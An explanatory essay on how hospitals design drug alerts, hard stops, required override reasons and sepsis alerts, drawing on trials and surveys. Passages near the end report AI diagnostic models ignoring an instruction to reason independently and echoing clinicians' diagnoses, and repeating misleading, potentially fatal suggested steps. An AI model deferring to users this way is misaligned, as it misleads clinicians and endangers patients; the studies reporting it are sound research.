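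Hospitals can use overrides to decide which alerts to remove, but they need to know why clinicians overrode the alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of a company that deploys clinical AI, gives the example of a nurse practitioner who rejects a recommended heart drug because he has never started a patient on it. If enough clinicians do the same, software that learns from their overrides will stop recommending a good treatment.

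### The two Philadelphia trials

In August 2006, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania began two trials at the same two hospitals, testing stronger alerts about drug orders for patients on warfarin. Each trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly junior doctors, to a new alert or to the existing arrangement.

Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested a block on prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the combination in the example of the 70-year-old woman. Strom called it one of the very few interactions "that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe how the block worked. The window displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited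 except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A doctor could get past it only by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Doctors entered that reason for seven alerts. Clinicians in the comparison group saw no block, but a pharmacist phoned them about the risk, as was already hospital policy.

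The researchers defined the desired response as not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way after 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57.2%) and in 20 of 148 equivalent cases in the comparison group (13.5%). The block worked best in the first three months and steadily less well after that, though a difference remained at the end.

The university's ethics board was at first so sure the block would work that it thought withholding it from the comparison group might be unethical. The board ended the trial after six of the planned seven months because the block had disrupted treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it preventively. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The researchers found no sign in the records that any of the four came to harm.

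Of the 52 patients in that group whose orders set off the block, four had their treatment disrupted, or about one in 13. The figure of 57% overstates how well the block worked, because a doctor who gave up on a drug that the patient needed would have counted as a success if the doctor did not reorder it within ten minutes. The researchers did not establish how many bleeds the block prevented, so the trial cannot show whether the block did more good than harm.

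The other trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), tested an alert for prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which also raise the risk of bleeding. The new alert required a response. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced by Syfrah (2009), the prescriber had to enter a reason for overriding it. The comparison group got the ordering system's standard passive message. Over 16 months, clinicians gave the desired response to 114 of 464 new alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%).

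| | Warfarin with the antibiotic | Warfarin with a painkiller |
|---|---|---|
| How to get past the new alert | Phone the pharmacy, or enter one specific reason | Enter a reason |
| Who could let the order through | Usually a pharmacist | The prescriber |
| How long it took | As long as the call took | Seconds |
| Comparison group | Phone call from a pharmacist | Passive message |
| Desired response with the new alert | 57.2% | 25% |
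| Desired response in the comparison group | 13.5% | 28% |
| Outcome | Stopped early over treatment delays | No benefit |

The painkiller alert required a little more effort but left the decision with the same person, who could make it in seconds. The antibiotic block required the doctor to find a phone, wait for an answer and justify the order to a colleague. These steps changed what doctors did, but they discouraged them from ordering the drug whether or not the patient needed it.

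The trials are not a perfect test of this explanation, because they used different drugs and different comparison groups. Doctors may find it easier to switch antibiotics than to find another painkiller for someone in pain. The painkiller result is also imprecise. After adjustment, it is compatible with anything from 31% lower odds of an inappropriate order to more than double the odds, so the required response may have helped slightly. (Whether having to write a reason changes decisions in other settings is a separate question.)

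Better wording in the window might have prevented some of the four delays, two of which were to warfarin. The window mentioned the pharmacy only for doctors who urgently needed the antibiotic. Its instruction for doctors ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic first, with no exception for a patient who needed both drugs.

### Later evidence on hard and soft stops

TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a review by researchers at Yale. They counted an alert as a hard stop only if a clinician could not pass it alone. Four of the 32 articles they reviewed compared hard stops directly with soft ones. Hard stops did better in three, including one where they saved money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In the fourth, about renewing orders to restrain patients, both kinds worked equally well. None of the four compared how often patients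 came to harm.

The Yale review also found that some clinicians had worked around the blocks. At one hospital, doctors had to record the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy before they could continue with a note template, so they stopped using it. In another study, researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold for a block. False data is worse than an ordinary override because the next doctor or nurse may rely on it. Clinicians accepted hard stops more readily where hospitals had involved them in the design and responded quickly to complaints, or where blocks were rare.

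More recent studies have mostly measured whether alerts change prescriptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that prescribing improved in 58. The share was lower in randomised trials (8 of 13) than in weaker designs (50 of 56), so the overall figure probably overstates how often alerts improve prescribing. Only 11 of the studies measured effects on patients, and seven of those found a benefit. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a US government review, rates the evidence that these systems reduce medication errors as moderate, and the evidence that they reduce harm as low. It adds that researchers have generally measured benefits and harms in different studies, which makes the net effect hard to estimate.

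*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software with three levels of alert at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. The software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
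| Warning | Change the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Change the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The differences between the levels are large, but the hospital did not assign prescriptions to them at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of error at each level. More than a third of the prescriptions stopped were for a single nasal spray. Pharmacists had revised the rule for children's doses in April, and the number flagged rose from between two and four a month to about 3,000 in May. Correcting the dose of a spray takes a doctor very little effort. When the software flagged a drug as wrong for the patient's condition, which would have meant rethinking the treatment, it stopped fewer than 2% of prescriptions. The kind of error may also explain why a warning that prescribers could override by writing a reason stopped half the orders in Shanghai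 but made no difference in Philadelphia. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better.

Hospitals can also improve soft alerts without blocking orders. In *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) planned to test interaction alerts tailored to intensive care, with units switching to them at different times. According to Bell and colleagues, the tailored alerts reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations and shortened stays in intensive care. Consultant360 reports that in a randomised trial by Lauffenburger and colleagues, published in January 2026, prompts based on behavioural principles led doctors to stop more of older patients' potentially unsuitable drugs.

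*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that a commercial machine-learning system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules. The new alerts were five times as likely to be relevant and led to over eight times as many prescription changes. If the last figure is per alert, the total number of changes fell by more than 90%. Having fewer alerts would be worth that drop if the old ones mostly prompted trivial changes, but not if the new system misses serious errors.

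### When a hard stop is defensible

Suppose doctors at a hospital order a certain pair of drugs 100 times, and 80 of those orders are mistakes. A soft warning prevents 20 of the mistakes and none of the justified orders. A hard stop prevents all 80 mistakes, 60 more than the warning, but delays all 20 justified orders. If one mistake in 30 leads to a serious bleed and one delay in ten causes serious harm, replacing the warning with the hard stop prevents two bleeds but seriously harms two other patients. The balance shifts towards the hard stop if fewer of the orders are justified, or if a pharmacist can release orders quickly enough that only one delay in 100 causes serious harm.

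| | Extra bleeds prevented | Patients harmed by delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 justified orders, slow release | 2 | 2 |
| 4 justified orders, slow release | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 justified orders, quick release | 2 | 0.2 |

A hard stop is therefore easiest to defend when the order is almost never right, the patient can safely wait, and someone can grant an exception quickly at any hour. A daily order of methotrexate for arthritis is a good candidate. Patients take the drug once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them, so a daily order is almost certainly an error. The patient can safely wait until morning for the right one. Duplicate laboratory tests can often wait too, although a patient who is getting worse may need the same test twice in a day.

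Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole was a poor candidate for blocking, even though the interaction is dangerous. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year at the Philadelphia hospitals were still getting both drugs after the trial, and that some of them, such as people with HIV, had good reason to. Patients with a serious infection or a high risk of clots can't safely wait three days for treatment. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist phone the doctor, which makes the pharmacist responsible for starting the conversation and doesn't leave the patient without the drug in the meantime.

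Exceptions are hardest to arrange at night, when a junior doctor may be covering several wards and fewer senior colleagues are around to ask. The person who grants them also has to look at the patient's case, which a second signature does not guarantee. In the study of critical warfarin alerts, pharmacists responded appropriately even less often than doctors did.

A hospital must also decide what happens to a flagged order if nobody answers. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes a system in which a flagged order reaches the nurses only after a pharmacist approves it, so the patient waits if the pharmacist is busy. In Shanghai, a prescription at the warning level went ahead if the pharmacist did not reply within 30 seconds, and the doctor's written reason was enough when no pharmacist was online. Pharmacists there reviewed only about 1%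 of flagged prescriptions, and doctors rejected 60 of their 220 objections. If nobody answers, a daily methotrexate order should stay blocked, but an antibiotic for a critically ill patient should go through.

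## Making doctors write a reason before they depart from a recommendation

Requiring doctors to write a reason is milder than blocking their orders, because they can still go ahead without anyone's permission. The requirement stopped half of the flagged prescriptions in Shanghai, but in Philadelphia it made no difference to orders for warfarin with a painkiller. Whether it helps depends on which overrides the extra work prevents.

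### The argument for making overrides take effort

Suppose a woman with bronchitis asks for an antibiotic at the end of her doctor's long day. Viruses cause most bronchitis, so guidelines advise against antibiotics. But prescribing one takes a few clicks, while explaining why it would not help takes five minutes, so a tired doctor may well prescribe it. If the software makes the doctor write why this patient needs the drug, prescribing is no longer such a quick way to end the visit.

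Tired people tend to take the option that needs the least effort, so it makes sense for that option to be the one that is usually right. Doctors are also more likely to think about a decision if they have to write a reason for it. The junior doctors interviewed in Australia could cancel an alert without reading it because they recognised its layout, but it is much harder to explain a prescription without thinking about it.

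Having to write a reason should also deter doctors from acting on weak hunches more than on strong evidence. A doctor who suspects pneumonia after hearing crackling over one lung can write that in a few seconds, but one who only feels that a patient seems run down may see how thin this looks in writing and accept the recommendation. Economists call this kind of requirement a screening device, because people show how good their information is by whether they will make the effort to act on it. The hospital can also use the written reasons to improve the tool, as the Utah team did with its insulin protocol.

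If all this works, a hospital does not have to choose between binding its doctors to its advice and letting them ignore it. They can still depart from it if they write a reason, which anyone with good evidence will be willing to do.

### The objection from lazy compliance

Requiring a written reason only for overrides discourages lazy dismissal, but it makes lazy compliance easier. Suppose the woman really does have pneumonia, and the doctor has recorded bronchitis without listening to her chest. The software advises against an antibiotic. Having never examined her, the doctor sees nothing to disagree with and can follow the advice without writing anything. This looks the same as careful agreement in the hospital's records.

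In a randomised experiment cited by *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. This experiment was not medical, but *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that in 9 of the 10 studies that examined this, clinicians performed worse when the AI was wrong. Being rushed may add to the harm, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent.

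The obvious remedy is to make accepting a recommendation take effort too, for example by having doctors record their own view before the software shows its recommendation. Following the tool would then take about as much work as departing from it, and a doctor who had not yet examined the patient would realise that they had no view to record.

Having doctors record a view before every recommendation takes far more time than asking for reasons only when they override. Suppose a doctor gets 100 recommendations in a day and overrides 10 of them. Writing a reason for each override would take 10 minutes at a minute apiece, while recording a view before all 100 recommendations would take 50 minutes at half a minute each. A hospital could ask for these views only on its most dangerous decisions, or on one recommendation in ten, chosen at random.

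A hospital can also learn more from recorded first views than from a list of overrides. The list covers only the disagreements that a doctor took the trouble to pursue. First views would also show the cases in which a doctor was right at first but then made a mistake by following the tool.

### Which overrides the effort stops

Suppose a clinician disagrees with a rule in 100 cases, each with only two options. In 40 of them the clinician has strong evidence and is right 80% of the time. In the other 60 the clinician has only a hunch and is right 30% of the time. The table shows what happens if nothing deters the clinician from overriding the rule, and then if added burdens stop different overrides.

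| Overrides that the cost stops | Overrides left | Right | Wrong | Gain or loss compared with always following the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| All 60 hunches | 40 | 32 | 8 | +24 |
| Half of each kind | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 30 strong cases and 30 hunches | 40 | 17 | 23 | −6 |

When the clinician can override the rule without writing a reason, the good overrides and the bad ones cancel out, and the results are the same as if the hospital had enforced the rule. If having to write a reason stops only the overrides based on hunches, the clinician does better than the rule. If it stops half the hunches and half the strong cases, it reduces the number of overrides without improving the results. If it leaves 10 strong cases and 30 hunches, the clinician does worse than the rule.

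If *s* is the share of strong cases that get through and *h* is the share of hunches that do, then with these numbers

gain over the rule = 24 × (*s* − *h*).

The formula does not include the amount of effort needed to write a reason. However much effort it takes, the requirement is useless if it stops the same share of strong and weak cases for departing from the recommendation, and harmful if it stops a larger share of the strong ones.

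Two rows of the table have 40 overrides remaining, but one has the best result and the other has the worst. A hospital that reported a 60% fall in overrides could have either result. To find out which, it would have to check a sample of the patients for whom doctors gave up on overriding the recommendation, and those patients do not appear in the list of overrides.

There is good reason to fear that requiring a written reason will deter justified departures more than unjustified ones. Writing a reason takes time and confidence, and clinicians with strong evidence may have little of either. A junior doctor covering four wards may see clearly that a score is wrong but follow it anyway, for lack of time to argue or out of worry about how a disagreement will look in writing. A confident consultant with a poor hunch can type "clinical judgement" in two seconds. A nurse who needs a doctor's approval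 before departing from a protocol faces a bigger obstacle than either of them.

Some strong reasons are also hard to write down. The nurse who worried about the man with black stools could easily write that he took a blood thinner. But "looks grey" reads like a hunch that the box should deter, even if the nurse has seen many patients bleed and is usually right about what that colour means. A required reason therefore favours evidence that people can put into words, which is also what designers can most easily add to the rule.

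The table counts all mistakes as equal, but a hunch that is right 30% of the time is worth acting on if following a wrong rule is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a mistaken override. For the man with black stools the ratio was 20. If the 60 hunches were all about patients like him, acting on them would prevent 18 serious bleeds at home and cause 42 unnecessary nights in hospital. Requiring a written reason would be a serious mistake if it stopped doctors from acting on those hunches. The argument for the requirement is strongest where overriding is the riskier choice.

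In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) report that a confirmation step made simulated psychologists 23% more likely to accept an AI's assessment of depression and trauma. This result cannot show whether extra effort stops the right overrides, because the program was written to turn an override into an acceptance whenever the simulated psychologist's inclination to override was weak. A hospital would need to demonstrate the effect in real clinicians.

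### Written reasons for antibiotics

The best evidence that writing a reason can change what doctors do comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing that Meeker and colleagues published in 2016. It included 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers studied visits for colds, bronchitis, flu and similar illnesses, which antibiotics don't help, and excluded patients with certain other conditions that might justify an antibiotic.

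Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describe how the researchers designed the trial. Most earlier programmes had tried to teach doctors the guidelines, on the assumption that they did not know them. The researchers suspected that doctors knew the guidelines perfectly well and prescribed anyway, partly because they felt pressure from patients. They therefore tested three ways of changing the situation in which doctors make the decision:

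- **Accountable justification.** When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, an alert summarised the guideline and provided a box for a reason. The clinician had to write it from scratch, with no menu to choose from, and it went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it.
- **Suggested alternatives.** The software offered a list of other treatments, such as medicines for the symptoms, and leaflets for the patient.
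- **Peer comparison.** Clinicians got regular emails with their own rate of needless prescribing and that of the best 10% in their region. Those outside the best 10% got the subject line "You are not a top performer", followed by a sentence about unnecessary antibiotics.

The researchers randomly assigned practices to none, one, two or all three of these interventions for 18 months. MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* gives the main results. The last column of the table shows how much further prescribing fell than in the control practices, adjusted for earlier trends and for practices that had more than one intervention.

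| | Visits with an antibiotic at the start | Visits with an antibiotic at month 18 | Extra fall compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

An extra fall of 7 points is a large effect for a text box, and it lasted all 18 months, whereas the Philadelphia block on prescribing warfarin with an antibiotic started to weaken after three. But prescribing in the control practices fell by 11 points without the box. Everyone in the trial had volunteered, taken a short course on the guidelines and agreed to let researchers see their records, any of which may have made them more careful.

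*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot of the same three interventions, found that the antibiotic prescribing rate for these illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all participants, and that none of the interventions had a significant effect of its own. If most needless prescribing stops after clinicians take a short course, asking them for a written reason can prevent little more, much as a weaning protocol added little in a well-staffed intensive care unit.

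### Effort, embarrassment and defaults

The clinicians in the antibiotic trial did not have to write a reason. If they left the box empty, the software added "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" to the patient's record, so a doctor willing to accept a little embarrassment could avoid the effort.

Persell and colleagues expected the box to work by making clear that prescribing was against professional standards, by exposing the decision to the doctor's colleagues, and by making not prescribing the default, since only prescribing the antibiotic now needed an explanation. People tend to stay with a default because it takes less effort, it looks like a recommendation, and they regret harm from something they did more than harm from something they left undone.

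The trial tested all of this together, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the effort of writing a reason. The Philadelphia alert for warfarin and painkillers also made doctors enter a reason and had no clear benefit, which suggests that the effort was not the main cause. The type of drug may matter too, because a doctor who decides against an antibiotic for a cold does not have to find a replacement.

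If requiring a reason works mainly by making doctors accountable, hospitals face a trade-off. A reason that colleagues will read is more likely to change what a doctor does than one that is stored in a database and never read. But it is also more frightening to write for a junior doctor who thinks that a senior colleague's favourite score is wrong. The trade-off hardly matters with antibiotics for colds, because there is so rarely a good reason to prescribe them.

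That rarity also limits what the trial can show about screening. The researchers counted nearly every antibiotic for these illnesses as a mistake, so almost all the overrides in the trial were weak by definition. A box that stopped prescriptions at random would have done just as well on this measure. The trial shows that requiring a written reason can greatly reduce departures from a guideline, which is a good reason to require one where departures are almost always wrong. It does not show that doctors with strong evidence were more likely to go ahead with a prescription than doctors without it.

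To know whether withholding an antibiotic was safe, a clinic has to follow the patients who did not get it. Meeker's team checked safety by tracking return visits within 30 days for possible bacterial infections, according to MDedge. Checking the recorded diagnoses is also worthwhile, because a doctor can avoid writing a reason by recording sinusitis, for which an antibiotic is sometimes right, instead of a cold.

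### After the box disappears

The researchers switched off all three interventions at the end of the trial and looked again a year later. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports that needless prescribing in the justification group had risen from 6.1% to 10.2%, while in the control practices it had drifted down from about 14% to 12%. The gap between them had therefore shrunk from about 8 points to about 2. (The starting figures differ slightly from the trial's own results for month 18.)

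Peer comparison had a more lasting effect. Prescribing in that group rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%, so it kept a lead of nearly 6 points. But the effect of such emails can fade too. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 29 practices in another programme that combined teaching with comparisons between colleagues. Prescribing for all respiratory illnesses had fallen from 35.2% of visits to 23.0%, but was 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, so about half of the improvement was lost.

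The box for written reasons would explain this pattern if it worked mainly by changing which option was easiest. Once it was removed, prescribing was again the quickest way to end the visit. The emails may have changed how doctors saw their own prescribing, which did not depend on a prompt appearing at the right moment. A hospital that relies on written reasons should therefore plan to keep asking for them rather than expect doctors to form a lasting habit.

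### Whether doctors' departures contain useful information

Everyone agrees on what doctors should do for colds. Requiring a reason is harder to justify where the guideline is only right on average, because doctors may sometimes depart from it based on knowledge it doesn't include. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022) examined one such decision, whether to give a blood thinner to someone with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause a stroke).

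Without treatment, about 5% of patients with atrial fibrillation have a stroke each year. Warfarin, the usual drug at the time, prevents many of these strokes but more than doubles the risk of a major bleed. From 2006, guidelines recommended using the CHADS2 score to decide who should take it. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke. Patients with higher scores should benefit more from the drug.

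The study covered about 5,800 doctors and 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the US health system for military veterans between 2002 and 2013. The researchers searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the score and assumed the doctor had started using it then. Before that, doctors gave a blood thinner to about half of their patients, almost regardless of the score. Afterwards, the prescription rate fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-scoring patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-scoring ones. Doctors who knew the score still departed from the guideline more than 40% of the time.

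To judge these departures, Abaluck and colleagues needed to know how much each patient would gain from treatment. They trained a model on patients from eight randomised trials, using many facts the score ignores, and checked its predictions on trials they had held back. Warfarin reduced the risk of a stroke by about 6 percentage points for patients near the top of the range and by about 3 points for those near the bottom. They then applied the model to the veterans and estimated how many strokes different ways of choosing whom to treat would have prevented.

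Treating everyone would have prevented 409 strokes per 10,000 patients in the first year and caused 187 major bleeds. The table shows what happens if doctors treat only about half.

| How doctors choose whom to treat | Share of the 409 strokes prevented | Strokes prevented per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| As they actually did | 49.4% | 202 |
| All know the score and are free to depart from it | 50.6% | 207 |
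| Strictly by the score | 56.3% | 230 |
| Strictly by the model | 60.3% | 247 |

Treating the same number of patients at random would have prevented just under 50% of the strokes, so the doctors chose no better than chance. Following the score strictly would have prevented 14% more strokes than the doctors did, without causing any more bleeds. Telling every doctor about the score would have achieved almost nothing by comparison. On these figures, most of the departures look like hunches, and even a crude deterrent to all of them would have helped.

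The weak point is that the doctors may have known things that neither the trials nor the records contained. Abaluck and colleagues looked for signs of this. If doctors tended to treat the kinds of patient who gained more than the model predicted, the same pattern should have appeared in the trial data, but it did not. They also added to their analysis dozens of facts from the veterans' records that doctors give as reasons for withholding warfarin, such as past falls, dizziness, kidney failure and alcohol abuse, but these explained very little of who got the drug. When they compared only patients with similar chances of dying, a strict rule still prevented 19% more strokes than the doctors had.

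Neither check accounts for information that was never recorded. A doctor who sees a man stagger into the room knows something about his risk of falling that may not be in his file, and a patient's refusal of warfarin counts as a departure from the guideline even though the doctor did nothing wrong. The researchers also had to assume that the drug adds the same risk of bleeding for everyone, because they found no reliable differences in the trials. But such trials tend to exclude people whom doctors consider likely to bleed, and departures are easiest to defend for those patients.

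Written reasons would help to settle this. The case for strict adherence would be much weaker if doctors mostly wrote reasons such as "fell twice this month" or "patient declined", and much stronger if they mostly left the reason blank. Abaluck and colleagues did not test such a requirement, but they mention it among several ways to increase adherence, suggesting that insurers could impose "hassle costs" on doctors who want to treat against the guideline. Their 14% estimate is for a rule with no exceptions, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of requiring a written reason.

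### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts people's habits and makes them think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of writing with AI, traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and naming an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. Designers of AI tools have adopted it to discourage users from accepting recommendations without thinking, for example by withholding a recommendation until the user has committed to an answer.

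*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 participants that compared three designs of this kind with two that only explained the AI's advice. People who saw only explanations often accepted wrong suggestions, and the forcing designs reduced this significantly. Explanations are of limited help because readers have to check them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone.

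But the forcing designs most helped people who already enjoyed effortful thinking, while a hospital most needs to reach doctors who would rather not think about the patient. *AI Watchdog* reports a later experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on these judgements, and the designs did worst among participants who disliked effortful thinking.

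Users also tend to resent these steps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that in earlier research the designs that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found most frustrating. Staff on a busy ward will find ways around a step they dislike. For example, a doctor who has to record a view first can type the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

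### Doctors who answer before the AI does

Everett, Bunning and colleagues directly tested the effect of having doctors record their view first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, they gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour, with help from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. One group wrote down their diagnoses and next steps before seeing the AI's, and the other saw the AI's answers first. Other doctors then graded all the answers without knowing who had given them.

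Doctors working alone scored 75%, and the same doctors scored 82% after seeing the AI's view. Doctors who saw it first scored 85%, but the difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's view first scored about 9 points higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Making doctors commit to an answer before seeing the AI's view therefore had no benefit in this trial and may have lowered their scores.

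The result is less damaging to the idea than it looks. The AI alone scored just under 90%, well above the doctors, so anyone who leaned on it heavily was bound to do well. Answering first is a protection against bad advice, and these six cases contained little of that. Doctors who had answered first did revise their work: their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Those 8% are the cases that a hospital would most want to study, and it could not have found them without the first answers. (A written first answer may matter in court too, if jurors ask what the doctor thought before looking at the screen.)

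The design also had a fault. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it evidently did not, and its second opinion often repeated the doctor's own diagnoses. In a sample of cases where the AI was given the doctor's three diagnoses, its own list included all three 48% of the time. Where it was not given them, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time.

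In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a doctor's opinion affects an AI's diagnoses. They gave 61 difficult published cases to eight AI models in 21 configurations, with no doctor's opinion, with an expert's opinion, or with an opinion that left out the correct diagnosis. The expert's opinion made the AI more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 20 percentage points on average across the configurations, though some of that gain came from the AI repeating the diagnosis the expert had named. The misleading opinion made the AI less likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 5 points on average, but the loss ranged from about 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, to nothing for a version of Gemini 3 Pro.

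The misleading opinions also included next steps that could hurt the patient. On average, the models repeated 32% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. When the researchers ran each model 20 times and kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs, the share fell to 5%. In the three models where the researchers tried it, telling the model that the doctor was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading opinions, and the models still benefited from good ones.

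A simpler precaution is to hide the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own. Software can save what the doctor writes, send the AI only the facts of the case, and then show the two answers side by side. The doctor's choice of facts would still influence the AI. For example, a doctor who is sure of bronchitis may not mention the crackling in one lung.

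## Sepsis alerts and call scripts that nurses are told to follow

A sepsis alert can appear when nobody has ordered anything, unlike drug alerts and boxes for written reasons, which appear when a doctor is about to place an order. It often goes first to a nurse. If the hospital has a protocol for such alerts, the nurse may have to start tests or treatment before any doctor has seen the patient.

### Two nurses who disagreed with an alert

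Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, got an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because she thought the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises what she told the Wall Street Journal in 2023. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for a flagged patient. She needed a doctor's approval to override it, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to a risk of infection and could add to his costs, and the test was negative.

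UC Davis described the rules differently, saying that it recommends the protocols but does not require them. It said that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care", and that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor. The two accounts conflict over what happens to a nurse who refuses, but in both her next step is to call a doctor. Nurses also act on what they believe the rule to be, so they can feel bound by a protocol that is officially optional.

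Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, refused to give a patient fluids after a sepsis alert. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start fluids through a drip. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding much fluid. The hospital would not discuss the case, but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

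Hart was objecting to the treatment, and the woman may well have had sepsis. A perfectly accurate algorithm would have led to the same instruction, because the protocol required fluids for every flagged patient, whatever the state of their kidneys. Nobody can know whether the fluid would have harmed her, and no trial has established how much fluid such patients should get. But Hart had a good reason to stop and ask, and the doctor agreed with him.

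The negative result does not settle whether Beebe's patient should have had the blood test. Leukaemia can cause some of the same signs as sepsis, but it also makes serious infections more likely. If missing sepsis is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test, staff should draw blood whenever the chance of sepsis is above about 2%. The test could therefore have been worth doing even if Beebe was right that her patient almost certainly did not have sepsis.

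Cases like these show that an alert can push a nurse towards something she thinks is wrong, but not how often this happens or how often the nurse is right. A nurse who dismissed an alert and missed sepsis is unlikely to tell a reporter, and a patient whom an alert saved is hard to identify. In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those, 31% said they were not allowed to override it and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. This means about 7% of all respondents reported such a prompt and could not override it at all. Nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to answer a union's survey. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, worries about the opposite problem. He told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their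 own observations.

### How a patient's record becomes an alert

Designers build a sepsis model by first labelling the records of many past hospital stays as sepsis or not. A program then identifies which combinations of vital signs, test results, drugs and medical history were associated with sepsis. On the ward, the software applies the resulting formula to each patient's latest data. The models made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, calculate a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses a threshold, decides who gets the alert when a score crosses it, and may silence repeat alerts for some hours.

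The labels used to train a sepsis model matter as much as its formula. Karandeep Singh, a doctor who tested Epic's first model, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can do well without helping doctors, by detecting that they are already worried.

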